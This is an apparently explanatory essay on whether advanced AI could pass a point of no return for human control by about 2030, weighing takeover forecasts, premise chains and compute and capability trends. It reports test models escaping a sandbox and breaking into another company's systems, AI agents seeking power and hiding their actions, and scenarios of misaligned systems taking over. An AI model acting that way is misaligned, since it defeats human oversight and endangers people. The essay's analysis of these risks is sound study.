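# Will advanced AI pass a point of no return for human control by around 2030? The arguments for and against

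## What would a point of no return for human control be, and who expects it by 2030?

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the point of no return is the date after which people can no longer significantly change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. Some researchers who build or test AI systems think that date could well fall by about 2030. Others think the danger is remote, and a few think the idea of such a date is confused. The debate is mostly about systems more capable than today's, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match skilled people across most or all mental work, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

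Loss of control is a broader term, meaning that AI systems act outside human direction and people have no ready way to bring them back under it. It can be local and brief. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Disempowerment would be the general and permanent version, in which humanity loses its say over its own future. It could happen gradually or through a sudden takeover.

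### Losing influence before losing power

The idea got its usual form in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters for planning is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", which might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. He was writing about career advice. People wanted to know when AI would take over, which they pictured as AI systems in firm political control, ordering humans about, because a plan that takes many years to produce results makes little sense if the takeover comes first.

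He gives three examples. Suppose a company has built a superhuman agent, a system that pursues goals on its own, and keeps it cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Rivals will soon build and release their own versions, because there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The only thing strong enough to oppose a released system would be another misaligned one. The conquest might take years, but it is already too late to prevent.

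A point of no return could also come without a superhuman system. Weak and narrow AIs could spread through the economy while their abilities improve much faster than safety techniques do, and they could make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. Or AI could be good at very little except persuasion, and persuasion tools could ruin public reasoning so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people who work on AI risk might themselves lose track of what is true.

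These cases differ a lot in who still holds power. In the persuasion case, humans run everything and no machine has disobeyed anyone, but people have become unable to use their power well. That may not be permanent, since political deadlocks sometimes break and a public that has stopped reasoning may start again. Kokotajlo stipulates that the economic and persuasion cases are hopeless but doesn't argue for it. Of these examples, only the boxed superhuman agent with rivals close behind includes a mechanism that would prevent recovery.

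Kokotajlo also concedes that influence may be lost over several years rather than on one day, and that the loss might have begun years ago. A critic commenting on the post thought this concession should have been the main point. The critic argued that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. For example, a one-kilogram ball falling from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can absorb 49 units can stop the ball at any time in the first five seconds, but a net half as strong can stop it only in the first two and a half, so the ball's point of no return depends on the net.

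The critic added that someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the influence was already lost, some when OpenAI was founded and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so by definition it cannot already have happened. His date is when most of the little influence that remains will be gone.

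That answer keeps the date but makes it depend on when someone applies the definition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human influence over the outcome is 100 today, will be 40 in 2029, and keeps falling, and that "mostly dries up" means a drop to a tenth. Someone applying the definition today would look for the year when influence reaches 10, while someone applying it in 2029 would look for the later year when it reaches 4, even though both assume the same decline. Influence also need not fall steadily. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people today are trying to steer something they can barely see, and that they will know more later and may be able to do more with that knowledge.

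A point of no return has no exact date that a historian could look up, but a claim about 2030 can still be definite if it specifies whose actions and which measures it covers. The claim makes most sense if it covers everyone, including governments, and the ordinary measures available to them today, such as halting training runs, regulating developers and switching systems off. It would then mean that by about 2030 these measures will no longer change the outcome much.

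### A chain of five premises

The main case for a date that early runs as follows.

1. Inputs and abilities keep growing. Developers keep raising training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that they use to train a model, and the models keep getting better. Two yardsticks for "better" are the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50% or 80%), and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.
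2. AI takes over AI research. An early sign would be a large coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. A later one is the Automated Coder, a milestone that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project defines by a choice: an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
3. Progress then speeds up sharply. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether one happens depends heavily on the returns to research effort, which modelers write as *r*. If *r* is above 1, a self-improving research workforce gets faster and faster; if it is below 1, the acceleration fades.
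4. The resulting systems are not under control. They are misaligned, and people fail to notice or cannot correct them.
5. The loss is permanent, and it happens by about 2030.

Paul Christiano has published a very similar chain of reasoning. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that helped turn language models into usable chatbots, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, Christiano (2026) warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He noted OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and said he thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better algorithms would yield more and better automated researchers, which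 would improve the algorithms again.

Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, summarizes the rest of the statement. Six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, could give agents reason to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it without more robust alignment.

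The date in this argument depends on how soon research is automated and how much it then accelerates. The claim that the loss of control would be permanent depends on what a superintelligence could do once it existed. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone might agree that a misaligned superintelligence would end human control forever but not expect one before 2060. Someone else might expect automated research by 2028 but think that people will catch and repair each failure along the way.

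### What happens when the premises multiply

The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the individual steps. It compares two hypothetical people who agree that inputs and abilities will keep growing but disagree about the rest. The numbers are invented, and each is the chance that a premise holds, given that all the earlier ones do.

| Premise | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | 0.6 | 0.8 |
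| Progress speeds up sharply | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The systems are not under control | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The loss is permanent by about 2030 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All four (product) | about 5% | about 40% |

Neither person holds an extreme view, and even the doubter gives even odds or better to three of the four premises. Their estimates differ by no more than a factor of about 2.3 on any one premise, but their conclusions differ by a factor of more than seven. Large gaps between published risk figures can therefore come from moderate disagreements that all lean the same way. The widest gap in this example concerns control, so the two would do best to discuss that first.

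A well-known objection to multiplying probabilities in this way is partly right. The product is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. People can easily judge each step by itself instead, which gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose four steps all depend on whether present training methods keep working, which has a 50% chance. If the methods keep working, each step has a 90% chance of happening; if not, each has a 10% chance. Judged by itself, each step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. The actual chance that all four happen is about 33%.

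Correlation between the premises can also lower their combined probability. If a visible acceleration frightened governments into action, the later premises would become less likely when the earlier ones had come true. The number of steps also affects the result. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, and ten give 35%, so an author who wants a small number can get one by dividing the argument into more steps without raising the probability of each.

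Careful conditioning does not fix the other part of the objection, which is that the chain describes only one route. In Kokotajlo's economic and persuasion cases, a point of no return would come without an intelligence explosion. If the doubter gave such routes a 5% chance in the worlds where the chain breaks, the total would rise from about 5% to about 10%. A product like the one in the table is best read as a lower bound on the total risk, and as a way to find out what two people disagree about.

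### Who puts a date on it

Many of the best-known estimates of AI risk have no date attached, or a date well after 2030, so they give the 2030 claim little direct support. Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, gave an estimate for 2030 in an open letter to his family, which he posted on X on 26 November 2026. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he thinks the probability that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of that year is similar to that of a coin toss, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". He also sees a 5 to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, and the possible reasons include a takeover by an out-of-control AI system.

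This is Jurkovic's personal estimate, not a METR finding, and it depends on a stated assumption. Deccan Chronicle's headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), leaves out that condition, so a reader would think Jurkovic expects even odds whatever anyone does about the risk.

In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Christiano said that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which means by November 2029 (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would do about as well as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Kokotajlo's point of no return comes no later than such a takeover, because once nobody can stop the systems, it is too late to change the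 outcome. The probability of a point of no return by a given date must therefore be at least as high as the probability Christiano gives to a lasting takeover by that date.

Christiano was reluctant to give an estimate, telling the audience that there is no quantitative model to consult and no reference class of similar events. He did say that the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and in as easy a way as they could. He hopes the chance is much lower because people won't do that, but he said the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. His even odds assume that reckless pace and have no explicit deadline, whereas Jurkovic gives even odds by the end of 2030 for any future without a substantial slowdown.

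In September 2026, Christiano gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which takes the figures from the technology site Gizmodo. The second and third years account for the other 11 points, so he expected the yearly risk to rise. By mid-November he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). His one-year figure had more than doubled in about two months, though the two questions may not match exactly.

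Christiano holds that AI brought more progress in mathematics during October than the field had made in the previous decade, and he asks what would follow if machine learning went the same way. Infobae reports that he raised his probability that AI progress will keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds, and that he called the data behind the change low-confidence. He also said that three METR researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, going through private data, and reached a similar conclusion that they could not publish. Outsiders will find it hard to adopt a probability that moved this far on evidence they cannot inspect, even though a forecaster should update when the evidence changes.

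Paul Christiano also said on a podcast in November that, without any slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to the newsletter thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In October, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reported him as seeing a "real chance" that within 6 to 18 months humanity would find it very hard to prevail against AI systems that chose to fight it. Both statements are about what AI systems could do. His figure for an actual takeover is much lower because it also depends on whether they would try, which is the control premise again, and on any slowdown he expects.

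The press often presents Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, as a second source for the very short dates. On 13 November 2026 he addressed the leaders of the European Union in Dublin, and Freedom Bunker headlined its story with an "18-month warning". That phrase comes from remarks he made in Toronto two days earlier, when he said he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and that Christiano's lectures, which put it at perhaps 18 months, terrified him. Hinton was repeating Christiano's estimate, so it should not be counted as a second forecast. Accounts of the Dublin session come from politicians who were there. In LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, the Irish premier Micheál Martin recalls a call for global regulation, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European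 Commission, recalls talk of "enormous risks" and "runaway AI". Neither mentions a date or a probability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027, people will have to choose whether to let AI systems train themselves, which he calls the "ultimate risk". Landymore summarizes the interview in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*. If people went ahead and it ended badly, that choice might well turn out to have been the point of no return, but Kaplan does not predict that it will end badly. He is optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests. He also allows that AI might never get better than it is today, though he doesn't believe it.

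Several alarming figures are not estimates for 2030. Alex Turner, a safety researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, gave roughly a one-in-three chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilization. He named no year, and he described the figure as an intuitive assessment, NDTV Profit (2026) reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. Extinction is also a much narrower event than a point of no return, which could leave everybody alive. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the same week, did mention the end of the decade, but he said only that people who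 build AI believe it *could* kill everyone by then.

On the other side, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. This leaves open whether he expects a loss of control that people survive. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science".

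In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) turns Huang's complaint into an argument. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at a leading company take it for an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Gold is right about the track record, and Christiano said much the same in Toronto. So these numbers add little to the arguments behind them, and a reader who rejects a premise has no reason to defer to the percentage. It's less clear that the speakers should keep their numbers to themselves. Christiano's three-year figure in September was 15%, and someone in the Toronto audience who heard only "high risk" could have thought it meant 15% or 80%.

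## Will computing power and spending keep growing until 2030?

The first premise is that developers will keep increasing training compute and that their models will keep improving as they do. How long this can continue depends largely on spending, because each larger training run needs more chips and electricity.

*AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that computing power drives most other progress in AI. Epoch argues that the most useful new algorithms are the ones that let developers use more computing power, and that developers increasingly use computing power to generate training data. It concedes that AI's abilities could improve faster than it predicts if computing power turns out not to be the bottleneck.

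Some direct evidence comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which compares models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The gains shrank somewhat among the largest models. The study covers only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores.

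A new method can also speed up AI progress without a jump in the growth of training compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute.

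### How far the trend would go

According to Epoch's dashboard, training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5x a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2x, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute and better chips for the rest.

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the yearly growth in training compute, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Companies have since released stronger models without publishing how much compute they used to train them, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports having limited data on closed models after early 2025.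 The claim that the 5x trend still holds in late 2026 is therefore mostly extrapolation.

If 5x annual growth does hold for five years, the largest run would grow by a factor of 3,125, from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ in mid-2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that about 2 × 10²⁹ was likely to be feasible by the end of the decade. The table compares Epoch's range for each physical limit with the extrapolated figure.

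| Limit | Largest run it allows by 2030 (FLOP) | Room for 1.6 × 10³⁰? |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | No |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Only near the top |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Yes, but above the central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Yes, within a very wide range |
| Latency (delays that more chips cannot remove) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Yes |

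Power is the tightest limit. Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts. On the same assumptions, a run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need nearly 50 gigawatts. That is slightly more than the 45 gigawatts that Epoch treated as the most any one developer could get, and more than twice what all US data centers drew on average in 2024.

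Epoch's 2025 report projected a similar endpoint, about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and still described growth of 4–5x a year as likely. Both statements can hold only if growth starts from a base lower than Grok 4. Epoch says the 2030 models will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report, which implies a base of about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would give a 2030 figure 16 times Epoch's.

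Training compute would have to grow about 3.3x a year to get from Grok 4's level to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030. At 5x a year, developers would have reached the same size in early 2029, so the physical limits would delay them by little more than a year. These limits don't rule out a very large increase before 2030, so someone who doubts the 2030 claim needs a stronger reason than a shortage of power.

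A lack of data could limit this growth. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse models, which use only part of the network for each word, need far more text per parameter than older designs. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens (word fragments), more than all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Repeating the same text helps up to a point. Epoch agrees that public human text could run out before 2027, but expects images, video and AI-written text to fill the gap. Reasoning training already relies heavily on such synthetic data, so I don't expect a lack of human text alone to stop the growth.

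Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that they will reach their economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep scaling at the same pace.

### Whether the money will last

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. If spending grows 84% and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as a year earlier, new computing power should grow about 2.7x a year. Epoch's measured figure for AI chips sold is similar, at 2.5x, down from about 6x in 2023.

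Training compute can grow 5x a year only if the largest runs use a growing share of the world's AI chips. In 2025 Epoch estimated that a single leading run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted, and that capacity was growing 2.3x a year. At those rates, if runs stayed the same length, the share would roughly double every year, and by about the middle of 2030 one run would need every AI chip in the world.

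The leading companies face a similar limit. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, their share would rise from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and to 80% within five. After that, they could keep growing at 4x only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring annual spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy.

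For now, the leading AI companies are still expanding very fast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. OpenAI also expects its data center capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing even faster, at 4x a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

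Supply is lagging behind demand. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and shortages of advanced chips and data center power have persisted, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that demand for tokens from AI models is growing about 10x a year, while supply is growing 3–4x. Companies short of chips must choose between serving customers and training the next model. In 2025, Epoch expected them to scale up both at similar rates, but that was before this year's surge in demand.

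Investors are also getting nervous. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day, according to Love and Soper's *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (2026). It still plans to spend significantly more in 2027. Bank of America thinks the big data center companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

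So far the strain has affected share prices much more than spending plans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for 2027, since many of the contracts and buildings are already in place. The expansion is much weaker evidence about 2029, because by then lenders will have seen whether the current spending paid off.

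Construction time also slows the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes around half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see returns before they commit more money must therefore wait longer at each step. Epoch estimated that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from about 2030 to about 2035. It based the 2030 date on growth of 2.2x a year, and OpenAI has since grown faster. Determined companies can also beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Chip factories are harder to speed up, and any not yet started will probably contribute little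 before 2031.

### What better algorithms add

Developers also learn to get more from the same computation. Researchers usually express this as a multiplier on training compute. For example, if a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the FLOP, algorithms have improved 3x. Effective compute is the actual compute times this multiplier.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate the gain at about 3.5x a year. The forum essay *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* uses 3x, plus a further 1.4x a year from better hardware. Even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, these two gains together would multiply effective compute by 4.2 each year, or by ten every 1.6 years.

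Larger figures often measure how fast the cost of inference, which means running a finished model, falls for a fixed level of ability. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that this cost falls very roughly 5–10x a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found very fast price declines, using the prices of running benchmarks. Some causes of these declines don't make the best model better. For example, chips get cheaper, and developers train small models to imitate large ones. Multiplying a figure like 10x by the growth in training compute would therefore overstate how fast the best models will improve. Catching up with last year's best model is easier than surpassing this year's, and the falling prices already include hardware gains that the compute trend also counts.

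A slowdown in compute could also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, the forum essay's 4.2x is too optimistic, and the supply of chips would also limit how far automated researchers could speed up their own work.

### Why fast growth now could mean an early date

People who expect dangerous systems by about 2030 often base their case on the fact that this growth cannot last. They argue that some unknown amount of effective compute is enough to automate AI research. Because effective compute is growing unusually fast now, they think the world is more likely to cross that threshold in any one of these years than in a later year of slower growth.

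A toy calculation illustrates this by assuming that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, and the chance of crossing the threshold in any given year is about 10%. If spending then levels off, so that hardware improves 1.4x a year and algorithms still improve 3x, the chance falls to about 5%. If algorithmic progress also slows in proportion to compute, the chance falls to about 2%.

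The figure of 12 is invented, and the estimate depends mostly on it. Someone who thinks the threshold could lie anywhere in the next 40 orders of magnitude would put the yearly chance at 3% even during the boom. The argument gives a reason to expect the yearly risk to peak before growth slows, but it can't show that the peak is high. It also assumes that more scale would be enough to reach the threshold. If AI systems lack some ability that nobody yet knows how to train, the timing of the crossing will depend on when somebody finds the method.

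The premise that growth must slow is much better supported. Epoch says the scaling of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon." The exception is AI that speeds up economic growth enough to pay for its own expansion. Epoch also warns against expecting compute growth to stop abruptly in 2029, since companies could keep spending at a constant rate on chips that are still improving. The risk would continue after 2030 at a lower yearly rate.

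### Toby Ord's case that scaling already buys less

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the slowdown will come sooner, because the newer ways of using compute work less well than the old one. In *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025), he argues that developers have stalled in scaling up pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They have turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models think for longer. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching a model to use a longer chain of thought, which makes every use of the model more expensive. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but pays for the thinking again with each answer.

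His best-known number comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. Giving o1 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so matching the 60-point gain through reinforcement learning would take twice as many orders of magnitude of compute, or 10,000 times as much.

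In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026." He adds that METR's time horizons may keep rising, because the benchmark takes little account of cost. Neither steady progress in 2026 nor, by itself, a longer time horizon in 2027 would therefore refute his forecast. A better test would be whether ability at a fixed price stops improving.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first use of a new ability can be expensive, but disputes that the cost stays high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. If costs fell tenfold a year,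 a task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch also thinks the 10,000x figure is based on little data. OpenAI's chart has only a few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training method can change the slope. In one smaller-scale study, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. But Epoch acknowledges that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the real fall in cost may be slower.

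Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that models use more compute per task partly because the tasks have grown, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. In another post, the nonprofit estimates that tasks models complete half the time cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. At that price, a model would still be much cheaper than a human after several failed attempts and some human checking. For the 2030 claim, this comparison with human labor matters more than the price of everyday use, because the first customer for an automated AI researcher would be a company that already spends billions of dollars on research.

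Ord could be wrong about costs and still be right that scaling will deliver less than its supporters expect. As he points out, reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and progress in mathematics and code may not carry over to judgment or long-term planning.

### What a slowdown would do to the date

Whitfill and colleagues turned a compute slowdown into dates. In their model, time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. As ideas get harder to find, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Both sources of progress then rise and fall with compute, which gives a simple rule:

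growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

Here *c* is a constant that they estimated from OpenAI's past. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. They applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because models reach 80% later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

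These dates are based on METR's older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Redwood Research now says the horizon doubles every few months. If that pace continues, AI systems could reach one-month tasks before compute growth slows, and the delay would be small or zero. The forecasting model also assumes that AI systems won't improve algorithms quickly without more chips.

A slowdown from about 2028 would therefore barely change a forecast of automated research in 2027, but it could push a forecast for 2030 well into the 2030s. For a point of no return to come by 2030, either the crucial abilities must arrive while spending is still rising fast, or AI research must become much less dependent on spending.

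## How far would the measured trends in AI ability reach by 2030?

More computing power brings a point of no return closer only if it makes AI systems more capable. People most often extrapolate the time horizon, a measure of ability that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In early 2023 the best model could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By spring 2026 the best model could do tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, and a few more years at that pace would extend this to tasks that take a year. It is much less clear that the trend carries over to ordinary research work.

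### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with results that a computer can check. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.

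An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve, at the shorter task length where the chance of success is 80%.

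Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 16 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every 16-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

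Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to any use of human time as the measure of difficulty, and GPT-5's results support him for single tasks. An average over many tasks can still rise steadily, but that trend applies only to the kinds of task included in the average.

### The series and its doubling times

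*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% horizons for leading models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

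Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months takes about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. The rate differs over other periods. METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that this may have sped up to every four months in 2024. When it released a larger set of tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. That estimate is probably a little too short, because in March METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

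The three-month rate also depends on a few recent models that METR could barely measure. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The seven-month rate rests on a longer record, but much of that record predates reasoning models.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, relied mostly on the slower rate when she predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with about a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

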